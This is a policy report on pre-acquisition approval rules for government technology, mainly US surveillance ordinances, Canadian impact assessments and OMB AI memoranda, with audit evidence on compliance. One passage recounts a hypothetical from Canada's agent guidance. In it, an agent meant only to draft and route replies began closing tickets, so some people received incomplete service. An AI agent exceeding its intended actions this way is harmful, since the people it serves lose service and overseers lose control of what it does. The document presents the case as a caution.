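# Pre-acquisition approval as a check on government adoption of AI agents

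## What is pre-acquisition approval?

Pre-acquisition approval is a legal or policy requirement that someone outside the requesting team review and permit a technology before a government acquires or uses it. In some US cities, the city council must vote to approve surveillance equipment before the police buy it. Canadian federal departments must complete a risk questionnaire before an automated system starts to make or support decisions about people. US federal agencies must follow White House rules on buying and using AI. Governments are now beginning to adopt AI agents, which take actions as well as produce text or scores, and whose powers and behaviour can change after the purchase.

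### How a government buys software

Governments obtain much of their software from outside suppliers, through a process called procurement. Details vary, but a full purchase usually starts when an office identifies a need, say a backlog of unanswered letters. Staff then write a solicitation, a formal invitation to compete for the contract. Suppliers send proposals, and a panel of employees scores them. *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025) describes one city where ten evaluators marked each proposal from 1 to 15 on several criteria, then picked three suppliers to give live demonstrations.

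The government chooses a winner and negotiates a contract that sets the price, the period and each side's obligations. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018) takes New York City's process as a model. There, this stage includes a background check on the supplier, sign-off by several oversight offices and registration with the city comptroller. The office can then start using the software. It supervises the supplier during the contract and, near the end, renews the contract, holds a new competition or stops.

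US federal purchases follow a similar path. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress, divides it into three phases in *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026). The pre-award phase covers planning and the solicitation, the award phase covers price negotiations and the choice of supplier, and the post-award phase covers supervision and closeout.

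An ordinary purchase already needs several signatures, most of which concern money and fairness to bidders. Mulligan and Bamberger (2019) point out in *Procurement as Policy* that US procurement law promotes values such as price, fair bidding and competition, and that it generally lets only losing competitors challenge a contracting decision. As a rule, nobody in this process has to ask how the software will affect the people the agency uses it on. Pre-acquisition approval adds that requirement, and it can also cover technology that an agency receives without competition, as a gift or through a grant.

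### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that works on a task over several steps, using tools such as databases, email or payment systems, with limited human direction. Official definitions are similar. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* describes agents as systems that perceive and act on their environment, often autonomously, to achieve specific goals. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (2026) also emphasizes goals and minimal human supervision.

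In an office that handles requests from the public, for example, a fixed scoring tool gives each request an urgency number by the same formula, and an employee reads the number. A chatbot drafts a reply when an employee asks for one, and the employee edits and sends it. An agent can read the request, look up the file, draft the reply, route the case to the right team and close the ticket. How much of this it does depends on its permissions, meaning the data it can read and the actions it can take in the agency's systems.

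Canada's guide uses a hypothetical agent of this kind as a cautionary case. The designers meant it only to draft replies and route cases, but some reply and routing actions could automatically mark a ticket as resolved in the ticketing system. During a surge in demand, the agent began to trigger closures. Some people received incomplete service, and employees had to reopen their cases. The harm came from the agent's ability to change a ticket's status, and it could have happened even if every draft was good.

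Autonomy also comes in degrees. The Government of Canada describes four levels for scheduling a meeting: software can suggest times, draft an invitation for approval, book the meeting itself, or keep watching calendars and rebook within set limits. A buyer who approves "a scheduling assistant" could end up with any of the four. The demands on the buyer rise with autonomy. Digital NSW's *AI agent usage and deployment guidance* (2025), written for agencies in New South Wales, Australia, treats standard change control as enough for fixed-rule automation. It adds monitoring of prompts and outputs for a chat assistant, and lists monitoring while the agent runs, bias checks and shutdown triggers for an autonomous agent.

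### The five parts of an approval requirement

Approval rules look very different, but each must settle the same five questions: what triggers the requirement, what file the agency must prepare, who decides, what standard they apply, and what happens after a breach. A weakness in any one of these can make the others ineffective. For example, a council can't apply its demanding standard to a purchase that doesn't trigger the requirement, and a careful file changes little if nobody has the power to refuse.

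One of the three relevant kinds of rule is the surveillance ordinance, a local law that requires an elected body to approve surveillance technology before a city agency acquires or uses it. The American Civil Liberties Union's *An Act To Promote Transparency and Protect Civil Rights and Civil Liberties* (2024), a model bill for cities, contains many of the usual features of these ordinances. Under the bill, the agency submits a surveillance impact report, which describes the technology, its costs and its effects on residents, and a use policy, which binds the agency to particular uses and to rules for the data.

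An algorithmic impact assessment is a structured questionnaire or review that rates the risks of an automated system and sets requirements based on the rating. Canada's is among the most developed. The Treasury Board of Canada's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* requires one for systems that make or support administrative decisions, meaning official decisions that affect someone's legal rights, privileges or interests. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* has 65 questions about risk and 41 about mitigation, and the answers place a system on one of four levels.

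The third family is the US federal acquisition rule. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees agency budgets and management, issued two memoranda on the same day in April 2025. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025) covers buying AI, and *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025) covers using it. The heaviest duties in the second memorandum apply to high-impact AI, meaning AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on rights or safety.

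The table compares the ACLU's model bill, the Canadian directive as it stood in April 2024, and the two OMB memoranda taken together.

| Part | Surveillance ordinance | Algorithmic impact assessment | US federal acquisition rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Seeking funds for surveillance technology, acquiring or borrowing it, or using it in a new way | Putting an automated decision system into production | Awarding or extending a contract for AI; extra duties for high-impact uses |
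| File | Surveillance impact report and use policy | Published results of the questionnaire | Initial list of risks and an early judgement on whether high-impact uses are likely |
| Who decides | City council, after a public hearing | Nobody in particular at levels I and II; the department's deputy head at level III; the Treasury Board at level IV | The agency's own officials |
| Standard | Benefits outweigh costs, civil rights are safe, and no group suffers a disparate impact | No single test; a higher level brings heavier duties | Fitness for purpose, sound contract terms and risk controls in proportion to the use |
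| Breach | Lawsuits, fines and deletion of the data | Measures that the Treasury Board considers appropriate | The agency must pause or stop high-impact AI that falls short |

Of the three, only the ordinance gives the decision to an elected council, which must hold a public hearing first. The Canadian and American rules leave it with the executive, often with the department that wants the system, although Canada's level IV decisions go to the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers. At Canada's two lower levels, the directive requires no special approval, and the department only has to fill in the questionnaire, publish the results and carry out any duties that follow.

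### Why act before the purchase?

The main argument for pre-acquisition approval is that an agency has more bargaining power before it signs a contract. It can still ask for changes or go elsewhere, and the supplier wants the sale. Reisman and colleagues, writing for the AI Now Institute, a research group, argued that review at this point lets the agency and the public raise concerns while they can still be negotiated, and lets elected officials object before any harm occurs. They borrowed the idea from environmental law, under which US federal agencies study the effects of a proposed action before committing to it.

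An agency that doesn't secure the rights it needs before signing a contract can be limited in how it uses the system it buys. Officials at the Federal Emergency Management Agency told GAO that they could not share the output of a damage assessment system with other federal and state partners because they had not obtained certain data rights when they awarded the contract. The agency had not asked for those rights before signing, when they would have been easier to get.

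Wisconsin's courts used COMPAS, a commercial program that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend, when sentencing a man named Loomis, who challenged its use. In 2017 the US Solicitor General advised the Supreme Court not to hear the case, partly because it was "unclear how COMPAS accounts for gender". Wisconsin's highest court had already ruled on the case, but nobody had settled that point. Mulligan and Bamberger looked for evidence that the state had deliberated about it when buying the program, and found none. This does not prove that nobody considered it, but they argue persuasively that Wisconsin let a supplier decide a matter of public policy. A reviewer with the power to withhold approval could have demanded an answer before the purchase.

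Money and habit are also reasons to review a system before an agency acquires it. The ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)* campaign objects that US police departments have spent hundreds of millions of dollars in federal anti-terrorism grants on surveillance equipment, usually without public debate. Residents who learn of a system after the agency has paid for it must argue about whether to abandon an investment. Data & Society's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Toolkit* (2026), a guide for government staff, places consultation before adoption, when an agency can still consider other solutions. Staff also adapt to a system once it is running. Canada's guide on agents warns that employees who hand decisions to agents may lose practice at the underlying work, which would make it harder to stop using the system. Suppliers gain from this dependence, and OMB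 tells federal buyers to look for signs of it during product demonstrations, before they award a contract.

However, many harms appear only once the software is in use. In interviews with city employees, Johnson and colleagues found that cities often have to sign a contract before they can get access to the software, and often do not renegotiate it afterwards. Some of the employees came to regret terms they had agreed to before the harms appeared. This makes the terms of the first contract more important, but the buyer has to settle them when it knows least about the software.

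An AI system may also change after it is approved. A model can become less reliable over time, which engineers call model drift, and GAO concludes that AI needs continuing assessment in a way that an ordinary product does not. Mulligan and Bamberger want far more deliberation before adoption, but they also stress that machine-learning systems keep making policy as they adapt. The comparison with environmental review is weakest here, because a dam changes little once it is built.

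The objection is stronger for some harms than for others. A buyer could have asked the maker of COMPAS about gender before signing a contract. But a reviewer reading a supplier's proposal would probably have missed the ticket closures in the Canadian example, because they arose from the combination of an agent and a particular ticketing system. A test on the office's own system, after purchase but before launch, would have been much more likely to catch them. Early review can help make such tests possible. For instance, the Canadian directive requires a department that uses proprietary software to make sure the government keeps the right to access and test it, and the contract is the natural place to secure that right. There is therefore a strong case for using review before purchase to ask questions that a supplier can answer and to secure rights that the buyer will need later, but little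 reason to stop reviewing after that.

### Approval to buy, to use, and for a particular use

A government's approval of a technology can be three separate decisions, though people speak of it as one. Approval to buy lets an agency sign a contract. Approval to use lets it switch the system on. Approval of a particular use lets it apply the system to one purpose, with certain data and powers.

US federal practice separates approval to buy an AI system from approval to deploy it. Under OMB's guidance, as GAO summarises it, an agency that has already awarded a contract still needs an authorization to operate from an appropriate official before it deploys the system. *The OMB Artificial Intelligence Memoranda* (Friedler and Selbst, 2026) also describes the memoranda's risk practices as conditions that agencies must meet before they can use AI. Canada's directive likewise governs use. It covers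 systems that departments build as well as those they buy, and it applies before a system goes into production. Systems in test environments are exempt, so a department can buy software and test it for months before it has to complete an assessment.

Approval of a particular use is narrower still. The ACLU's model bill requires a new council vote when an agency wants to use technology it already owns for a purpose, or in a manner, that the council has not approved. OMB's definition of high-impact AI also depends on what the output is used for, so the same product can be high-impact in a benefits office but not in a mailroom. The buying memorandum tries to get agencies to consider use earlier by telling them to identify "reasonably foreseeable" uses while they are still defining their requirements, though uses of general-purpose software are hard to predict.

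Suppose a city council approves a contract for an agent that drafts replies to housing complaints, and a security official then authorises it to run on the city's network. Six months later, a manager lets it close complaints without review, and another office connects it to the system that refunds parking fines. The city has bought nothing new and the software may be unchanged, but the agent now has two uses that nobody considered at the start. A rule that covers only the contract would not apply again until renewal. A rule like the ACLU's would send the changes back to the council, if the agent counted as surveillance technology. Canada's directive, if it covered the agent, would call for an updated assessment, because departments must review their assessments when a system's functionality or scope changes. Canada's newer guide on agents advises departments to reassess the risks whenever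 an agent's tools, data sources, permissions or scope change.

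## What does a surveillance ordinance require before a purchase?

In 2016 the ACLU began a campaign called Community Control Over Police Surveillance to have elected councils, rather than police chiefs, decide which surveillance equipment a city acquires. The ACLU also wrote a model bill for cities to copy. By the early 2020s about twenty US cities and counties had passed similar laws, though the exact count depends on how much a law must require to qualify. New York City's law, for example, doesn't give the council a vote on individual technologies.

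Cities were still passing such laws in 2026. On 23 April the Austin City Council (2026) added a chapter to its code on how city departments adopt, acquire, use and review surveillance technology. *Item 29* (Y'ALL, City Hall, 2026) reports that the vote was 10–0. *Pflugerville City Council passes SAFE Act to regulate AI, surveillance* (Leh, 2026) reports that Pflugerville, a nearby city, passed its own act on AI, surveillance tools and data sharing in October, soon after it cancelled a contract for Flock cameras. In Anchorage, three Assembly members proposed *AO No. 2026-108* (Anchorage Assembly, 2026), which would require the Assembly's approval before the city acquires surveillance technology.

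Some cities have loosened their older laws. San Diego's 2022 ordinance gave departments one year to get approval for their existing technology. The council later extended that to four years, and in January 2024 it voted to exempt police databases and some security cameras, over the objections of privacy advocates, according to KPBS's *San Diego exempts police databases, security cameras from surveillance transparency law* (2024). San Francisco voters relaxed the rules for their police two months later.

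### The model bill

Under the ACLU's bill, an agency needs the council's approval well before it buys surveillance technology. It must get permission to apply for a grant or accept a donation for the technology, and to invite proposals from suppliers. It also needs permission to acquire the technology without paying for it, or to share the technology or its data with anyone else. A police department that has owned cameras for years would therefore need a vote before it gave a neighbouring force access to the footage.

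The bill applies regardless of price. The City of Palo Alto's *Surveillance and Privacy Protection Ordinance* (2018) also explicitly requires the council to approve contracts "of any type and any amount" that include new surveillance technology, even where staff could normally sign them on their own.

The bill requires the agency to explain in its surveillance impact report how it will choose locations if it doesn't plan to cover the whole city evenly, and to name a specific safeguard for each possible harm to civil rights. The use policy must list permitted and prohibited uses, the data the agency will collect, who may see it and how the agency will check for misuse. The agency must also explain why a shorter retention period would not be enough. Both documents are legally enforceable, and the public must have at least 21 days to read them before the council's hearing.

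After the hearing, the council applies the three-part test described earlier, whose last condition is that no group may suffer a disparate impact. Read literally, that condition would rule out much police equipment, because police rarely patrol every neighbourhood equally. But the bill has no method for measuring benefits or disparate impact, so in practice the council makes a political judgement. Instead of the disparate impact condition, San Diego requires its council to find that no effective alternative would cost less and intrude less on civil rights. This is probably easier to apply, because staff have to list the alternatives they considered and explain why each falls short.

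For equipment that agencies already own, the model bill gives them 120 days to start the approval process. They must stop using the equipment if the council has not approved it within 180 days of receiving the documents. San Francisco has no such cut-off, so a department may keep using its existing technology until the Board of Supervisors, the city's elected legislature, acts on a policy for it.

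Approval under the model bill is also provisional. Every year the agency must report how it used the technology, who it shared data with, what complaints it received, what the technology cost and whether some groups bore more of the harm. It then holds a public meeting, and the council applies the original test again. If the technology no longer passes, the council must end its use or change the policy. San Francisco also requires what it calls an annual report, but after the first one it is due only every two years.

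The bill lets any person sue over any violation, and a plaintiff who wins recovers legal fees. Knowingly breaking the law is a misdemeanour, with a fine of up to $2,500 for each violation. The agency can't use data it collected unlawfully as evidence and must delete it, after giving a copy to any criminal defendant whom the data might help. Contract terms that conflict with the law are void, including non-disclosure agreements that might keep a council from learning how a product works.

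### What counts as surveillance technology?

These duties apply only if the product meets the legal definition. The model bill's very broad definition covers any electronic device or software "capable of" collecting or processing information that could be linked to a person or group.

Californian cities use a narrower phrase. The administrative code of the City and County of San Francisco (2019) covers technology "used, designed, or primarily intended to collect, retain, process, or share" such information. San Diego City Council's *Ordinance Number O-21762* (2024) has almost the same wording, "used, designed, or primarily intended to observe, collect, retain, analyze, process or share". The City of Berkeley's definition also starts with "used, designed, or primarily intended", but follows it only with "collect", so it is harder to apply to software that only analyses data from elsewhere.

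These definitions don't cover a product that is capable of surveillance but was not designed or mainly intended for it and is not yet used for it. Suppose a city buys roadside cameras to count cars, and the cameras are sharp enough to read licence plates. The model bill would treat them as surveillance technology from the start, but San Francisco or San Diego could argue that it was buying a traffic counter. The cameras would meet those cities' definitions once staff began to record plates, because the definitions include the word "used". By then the city would already own the cameras, and someone would have to notice the new use.

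Both Californian cities narrow their definitions further by excluding 17 categories. San Francisco's exclusions include ordinary office equipment, business records and emergency dispatch systems. San Diego excludes case management systems, fixed cameras that protect city buildings and some police analysis software. It also excludes software the city uses to handle residents' service requests and complaints. The agent in the earlier example, which drafts replies to housing complaints, would therefore probably not need a council vote in San Diego, however much personal information it reads.

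The requesting department is often the first to decide whether the ordinance covers a product. In San Diego, departments check new tools against the ordinance's definition themselves, according to Axios' *How San Diego gets surveillance tech approved* (2026). A department that reads the definition narrowly can avoid sending a product to the council without openly defying the law.

San Francisco bans city departments from using face recognition, but many ordinary devices come with it. Before obtaining such a device, a department must find in writing that it is not buying the device for face recognition, that the manufacturer installs the feature as standard, that the city needs the device's other functions, and that no version without the feature is available. The department must then certify every year that it is following the rules. Unlike the general definition, this process makes the buyer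 look for an unwanted ability before the purchase, but it works only because the law names that ability in advance.

### A licence-plate reader, from request to vote

Suppose the San Diego police want a new network of licence-plate readers, cameras that record passing plates with the time and place. The ordinance names these readers as an example of surveillance technology, so the police can't easily argue that the ordinance doesn't cover the network.

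The police first draft the impact report and the use policy. The San Diego Privacy Advisory Board's *A Guide for Complying with the TRUST Ordinance* (2026) recommends writing the two together, because a risk that staff identify for the report may require a new safeguard in the policy. One sample risk is that an employee uses a system for a purpose the city hasn't authorised. The safeguard is to require a valid incident or citation number for access, and the audit checks that the program won't proceed without one. A rule like this would suit a licence plate database, since an officer could otherwise look up a neighbour or a former partner.

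The police must next hold at least one public meeting in every council district where they plan to use the readers. Then, before inviting proposals from suppliers, they must send both documents to the Privacy Advisory Board, which reviews each technology for the council.

The board discusses the request at its next meeting. It can support the readers, support them with changes to the policy, object, or take no position. Its advice does not bind the council, and if the board has not acted within 90 days, the police can take the request to the council anyway.

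The council then decides whether the readers meet its three-part test and may rewrite the use policy before approving it. After approval, the police can sign contracts through the city's usual purchasing process, with no further public review unless a contract would expand what the technology can do. San Francisco likewise requires no new vote for a purchase that complies with a policy its Board of Supervisors has already approved. The city's *OCA Technology Purchasing Guidebook* tells departments to develop the policy before the city signs the contract.

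In both cities, then, the main decision is about a policy rather than a contract. This preserves the city's bargaining power, but the council may vote before anyone knows which product the city will buy or on what terms.

Updates to an approved system don't automatically go back to the council. Instead, San Diego's annual report must list software updates, hardware upgrades and settings changes that expanded or reduced the technology's abilities. The guide tells departments to ask the supplier if they don't know what has changed, and warns that leaving maintenance to a supplier without close monitoring is "no longer acceptable practice". But the report reaches the council only after the changes have happened, up to a year or so later.

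### Austin puts the contract before the council

The City of Austin's *Transparent and Responsible Use of Surveillance Technology (TRUST) Act* (2026), a draft resolution that went to the council in February, set out what staff should put in a later ordinance. Departments would submit a proposed contract as well as a use policy, and the contract would have to include the relevant parts of the policy. Council members could then check whether a promise to delete footage, for instance, also bound the supplier.

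In *Item 29*, a message to colleagues the day before the final vote in April, the sponsor, Vela, proposed publishing these documents four weeks before a decision instead of two. He argued that two weeks gave the public and council offices too little time to study a complicated technology. The final ordinance has the four-week rule, according to Bradshaw's *What To Know About Austin's TRUST Act*.

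The draft resolution also had a large exception, under which the council would not need to approve a technology if a privacy impact assessment found "no or minimal risk" to privacy and civil liberties. The city manager's office would prepare the assessment in consultation with the city's security chief and lawyers. The draft listed ten warning signs that weigh strongly against such a finding and gave licence-plate readers as an example of the first, so a plate reader would almost certainly go to a vote. For a less familiar product, the city manager's office would in effect decide whether the council votes.

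A dispute over cameras in Austin's parks helped produce these rules. The parks department had tested mobile camera trailers to reduce car break-ins, then proposed a contract of up to $2 million with LiveView Technologies. The city promised in its documents that the system would not use face recognition or record sound, and that the city would delete video after 60 days, according to GovTech's *Austin Weighs Pause of IT Consolidation, Adopts Surveillance Rules*. The city withdrew the proposal in the summer of 2025 and again in February 2026 after public opposition, according to Thompson's *Austin surveillance guidelines passed* (2026).

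*Austin City Council approves mobile park security camera contract* (Shen, 2026) reports that the council narrowly approved a contract for mobile park cameras on 3 December 2026, after opponents had delayed them by more than a year. The close vote suggests that the council's approval was more than a formality. But the first two withdrawals came before the ordinance existed, so public pressure and the council's ordinary power over large contracts must explain much of the delay.

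### Police, emergencies and lawsuits

The table compares the model bill with the laws of three large cities.

| | ACLU model bill | San Francisco | San Diego | New York City |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who advises? | A community committee, on general principles | The city's Committee on Information Technology, after a public hearing | The Privacy Advisory Board, on each technology | Residents, by sending comments to the police |
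| Who decides? | City council | Board of Supervisors | City council | The police department |
| Are police exempt? | No | Partly: they can use a technology for a year before submitting a policy | Only for work on federal task forces | No; the law covers only the police |
| Emergency exception | A declared state of emergency | Imminent danger of death or serious injury; seven days at most | Danger of death or serious injury, or imminent danger of major property damage; until the emergency ends | None needed, as there is no approval to waive |
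| Can residents sue? | Yes, anyone can | Yes, if affected, for a court order | Yes, if affected, for damages | The law creates no right to sue |

New York's law, the Public Oversight of Surveillance Technology Act of 2020, requires the police to publish a draft policy 90 days before they use a new technology and to accept public comments on it. Once the police publish a final version, they can use the technology. Council members can object, hold hearings or pass another law, but they can't vote on the technology itself. The law therefore requires disclosure but not approval before a purchase.

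San Francisco also lets its district attorney and sheriff exempt themselves when they investigate or prosecute crimes. They must certify in writing that they need a particular technology and explain why following the ordinance would obstruct their work. If the explanation would also obstruct their work, they can say so instead of explaining. The Board of Supervisors may call them to a hearing about the exemption.

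All the approval laws allow some emergency ("exigent") use without prior approval. The model bill's exception is narrow in one respect, because it applies only when a government has declared an emergency. A kidnapping would not normally qualify under the model bill, but it probably would in San Francisco and San Diego. San Francisco departments must stop within seven days, or sooner if the danger passes, and report to the Board of Supervisors within 60 days of the start of the emergency. San Diego sets no fixed number of days, but staff must report the use in writing immediately.

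After an emergency in San Diego, staff normally have 30 days to return the equipment. If they submit the documents for ordinary approval within that time, they can keep it during the review, though they can't use it in ways the ordinance forbids. A department can therefore have the equipment before the council votes, which weakens the council's position much as a completed purchase does. To limit the exception, Austin's draft stated that general crime reduction, traffic safety and routine police work don't count as emergencies on their own.

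San Francisco and San Diego both give the city 30 days to correct a violation before a resident can sue. The delay avoids the cost of lawsuits over honest mistakes, but it also makes it less risky for a department to skip approval and fix the problem only if somebody complains. In San Diego, a resident who wins can recover at least $1,000 or $100 per day of the violation, whichever is greater. The ordinance caps legal fees at $15,000, which may not cover the work in a dispute over a complicated system, so lawyers may be reluctant to take such cases.

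## Have surveillance ordinances constrained what agencies use?

A surveillance ordinance can constrain an agency by making it disclose what it uses, by changing the terms of use, or by stopping it from using a technology. There is good evidence that ordinances have made agencies disclose what they use, some evidence that they have changed the terms of use, and very little that they have stopped agencies from using a technology. Much of this evidence comes from San Francisco, where the ordinance took effect in July 2019 and city auditors have tested whether departments follow it.

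### The San Francisco audit

The fullest account is a 2025 audit by the San Francisco Controller's Office, *The City Should Consider Risk-Based Monitoring of Surveillance Technology*. The auditors selected 11 of the 22 departments that had an approved use policy and checked how one technology in each had gone through the process. For a separate group of 12 departments, they checked the annual reports on one technology each.

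Both groups were convenience samples rather than random ones, so the results can't give a compliance rate for the whole city. Both also excluded departments that had never obtained an approved policy. The tests covered policies from before November 2023 and annual reports for 2022 and 2023, so they predate the looser police rules that voters approved in March 2024.

Most of the departments did not follow the approval procedure exactly. Some posted documents late on their own websites, or not at all. The auditors conclude in one place that these lapses had no significant effect, because the Board of Supervisors publishes each draft policy and votes on it twice anyway. But elsewhere they write that late or missing posts deprived people of a chance to comment. The first view is more convincing for the draft policies, since residents could read those on the Board's website.

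The annual reports were a bigger problem. All 12 departments submitted them on time, but some contained almost no information. The Fire Department wrote only that "The technology has been used according to policy" in its report on drones. The homelessness department wrote that its security camera had been effective but gave no data. The police reported how many alerts their gunshot detectors had produced but not how many were correct, whereas San José, in its own report, classed 64% of its detectors' alerts as real gunfire and 19% as false alarms. San Francisco's supervisors can't weigh a technology's benefits against its costs from a count of alerts.

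The auditors also examined six reports that the police had filed after using technology without approval in emergencies. Four were on time, and two were late, by 8 and 45 days. The police explained that one of the late reports was their first and that staff had been unsure whether the ordinance covered the other incident, and the auditors found these reasons reasonable. But the city keeps no central record of emergency use, so the auditors could examine only the reports that departments had posted online, and only the police had posted any. The figures therefore omit any emergency use that a department never reported.

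Besides lacking a central record, the city had no office responsible for monitoring compliance with the rules on emergencies, complaints and publication. Departments investigated complaints against themselves and reported the results. The Committee on Information Technology, which administers the ordinance, received no extra money for the work and assigned one full-time employee to it. By comparison, San José's privacy and AI team had four full-time employees and one part-time employee.

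That one employee also had to put every technology through the same process, whether it was a device that anonymously counts park visitors or a drone capable of face recognition. The auditors recommended matching the scrutiny to the risk, as San José does. The Board of Supervisors disagreed, replying that the committee had already adopted a risk-based approach in practice, and also that the city treats all surveillance technologies as risky "to promote equity and consistency across departments". These two replies seem inconsistent. The City Administrator accepted the auditors' other five recommendations, including a review of whether the committee needs more staff.

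In 2026 the Board considered a bill that would require such audits every five years instead of every year, according to the San Francisco Public Press. Lee Hepner, who helped write the ordinance, objected that within five years a department could lawfully erase the relevant data and the deadline to sue could pass.

### The equipment police already had

San Francisco departments should have submitted use policies for all their existing equipment by December 2019. The Board adopted its first policy in July 2021, and the city had approved 53 by August 2024. But 31 technologies that departments had owned since before the ordinance still had no approved policy, and 22 of those belonged to the police. The committee blamed the backlog on short staffing and the pandemic.

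The San Francisco Committee on Information Technology's newer *Biannual Surveillance Technology Inventory Report* (2026) lists 93 technologies with an approved policy in March 2026 and 37 in use without one, 26 of which the police own. The 37 can't be compared directly with the auditors' 31, partly because the report counts one public Wi-Fi network eight times, once for each department that runs it.

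The police own only three of the 93 approved technologies: a gunshot detection system, licence-plate readers and access to privately owned cameras. About 30 are social media tools, such as Hootsuite, that the Board approved for many departments on one day in December 2023. San Francisco has therefore completed the process mainly for libraries, museums and offices, and much less often for the police, the department that most worried the ordinance's supporters.

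The police equipment without a policy includes biometric systems, several tools for extracting data from devices, and software for monitoring social media, as well as fairly minor items such as a telephone that officers throw to a hostage-taker. Departments can keep using all this equipment until the Board acts, so delay does them little harm. The Board approved no policies between September 2025 and March 2026. The Adult Probation Department's ankle monitors had been waiting for a vote since October 2022, when the committee's advisory board reviewed them.

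The exemptions for the district attorney and the sheriff remove more equipment from review. The auditors counted 26 exempt technologies at the District Attorney's Office and 22 at the Sheriff's Department, including face recognition software at both. The two offices argued that impact reports and use policies would help criminals avoid detection. The exemptions can produce arbitrary results. For example, the ordinance covers location tracking devices when the police or a probation department uses them, but not when the sheriff does. The auditors suggested requiring a policy and monitoring reports but keeping sensitive details confidential, which would address the concern about detection without a complete exemption.

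### Proposition E

A ballot measure, Proposition E, loosened the rules for police in March 2024. The police no longer need an approved policy for body cameras or for drones in vehicle pursuits, even if the drones use face recognition. The police chief alone can authorise new public cameras. The police may pilot other new technology for up to a year before submitting a policy, and can then keep using it until the Board approves or rejects the policy.

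KQED's voter guide *Proposition E* reports that the measure's supporters argued that oversight delayed the police. The San Francisco Controller's Office describes the aim as reducing administrative work so that the police can use technology more efficiently. The complaint has some basis, since the city took two years to approve its first policy and has left some proposals waiting for more than three. Board member Matt Dorsey has called the ordinance "absurdly detailed and onerous". However, much of the delay came from the city giving the work to one person, and more staff would have helped without removing the approval requirement.

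The auditors are concerned that the exemptions let the police collect data about residents without public comment, safeguards or a vote, making improper monitoring and profiling more likely. Proposition E also lets the police keep using new technology while the Board delays, whereas the original rule kept it out of use during that time. As a result, a one-year pilot can last much longer than a year.

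In March 2026 the city listed one police pilot under the new rule, a product it calls "Video Analytics with AI". The inventory gives the product's name, category and department, but not what the software looks for in the video or what officers do with the results. A use policy would have to cover these things, and the police don't have to submit one until the pilot year ends.

### How often do elected bodies refuse?

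In an early review, *Fourteen Places Have Passed Local Surveillance Laws. Here's How They're Doing*, Fidler (2020) found active oversight in seven of the fourteen places and none in four. Two laws were too new to assess, and Fidler could not verify the status of Nashville's. Santa Clara County, Oakland and Davis had gone furthest, approving purchases or policies, demanding changes to policies and completing annual reports. The four places with no active oversight were mostly small and may have had nothing to review.

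Fidler judged the laws promising, but the study measured whether a council held reviews and received reports, not whether the police used less surveillance or used it differently. Only three of the fourteen laws banned non-disclosure agreements with suppliers, which Fidler considered a weakness.

San Francisco seems never to have refused a surveillance technology outright. Aaron Peskin, who wrote the ordinance and later left the Board, told a panel in February 2026, "We approved over 100 different surveillance technologies. We did not turn down one," according to American Community Media's *Sanctuary or Surveillance?* Peskin was speaking from memory, and the city's own list has 93 approvals, but neither total includes a refusal.

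San Francisco's approval total could mean that the Board approves whatever departments ask for, or that departments improve or drop weak proposals before a vote, as Austin's parks department did with its camera contract even before the city had an ordinance. A count of votes can't distinguish between these explanations, and it leaves out proposals that departments never made because they expected to lose. The total is also weak evidence of lax review because so few of the approvals concerned the police. Most were for security cameras in public buildings and software for managing social media accounts.

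When a controversial police request did reach the Board, the Board changed the request's terms. In 2022 the police asked for permission to watch live video from private cameras in some situations, including life-threatening emergencies and large events. Axios' *What your supervisor thinks about police surveillance* (2022) reported that the Board approved the policy seven to four, with an expiry date 15 months after it took effect. Peskin said in a statement issued by the City of San Francisco that the Board would re-evaluate the policy using a year of police data.

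The policy and its reporting requirement both outlasted the policy's original expiry date. In the first half of 2026 the police made 11 requests for live monitoring, which led to ten arrests, according to the San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Non-City Entity Surveillance Camera Policy Quarterly Report* (2026). Residents would probably not have these figures without the ordinance. The figures show that the police use this power rarely, but not whether officers could have made the arrests without the cameras.

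An approved policy constrains an agency less when nobody checks how the system is set up. San Francisco has had an approved policy for police plate readers since 2021, and California law forbids police from sharing plate data with agencies outside the state. Yet a class action filed in February 2026 alleges that the supplier, Flock Safety, let those agencies search the San Francisco police database more than 1.6 million times in seven months. Incorrectly set permissions may have caused some of the sharing, according to The Voice of San Francisco. If so, a vote on the policy could not have prevented that sharing, but a routine check of the access logs might have caught it early. San José's privacy office already reviews such logs for the city's plate readers.

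In Berkeley, a report on surveillance technology revealed a similar but smaller problem. Police had found that three statewide searches mentioning federal immigration agencies included the city's license plate data, and they restricted access to it. The disclosure came with a change in practice, although American Community Media describes the information as "buried" in the report.

San Diego is the clearest case of a council ending the use of a technology, but it did so years after approving it. PANA's *The Flock fight was not a one-off* (2026) recounts that about a decade ago the city agreed to spend $30 million on streetlights with cameras and sensors. The city presented them as a way to manage traffic. Residents protested when they learned that police were using the cameras, and the protests led the city to shut the network down. In 2023, after the surveillance ordinance had passed, the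 council approved a new version that included plate readers.

On 16 November 2026 the San Diego City Council voted 7–0 to stop using Flock's technology. A majority had voted to keep the contract five months earlier, according to PANA's *San Diego City Council votes unanimously to end use of Flock* (2026). In *San Diego City Council votes to remove ALPR cameras and Smart Streetlights*, Hindmon and Rusch (2026) attribute the decision to members who changed their minds as concern grew about privacy and police abuse.

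The ordinance only partly explains the move to cancel the contract. *Council Takes First Step Toward Canceling Flock Contract* (McWhinney, 2026) reports that the proposal went through the council's budget committee as a contract cancellation, and *City Council committee votes to end San Diego's use of Flock ALPR* (Bowen, 2026) reports that the mayor could veto it. A council can cancel contracts without a surveillance ordinance. The ordinance's hearings and annual reports may have given opponents more information and more chances to object, but public pressure had also closed the first streetlight network before the ordinance existed.

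### Enforcement by lawsuit

No office in San Francisco enforces the ordinance, so enforcement depends largely on residents who sue. In 2020 three activists sued the city because police had used a business district's cameras without the Board's approval during that year's protests over the murder of George Floyd. The trial court ruled for the city in 2022. It decided that the cameras were existing technology, which police could keep using, because the district had let police use them during the Pride celebration in June 2019, weeks before the ordinance took effect.

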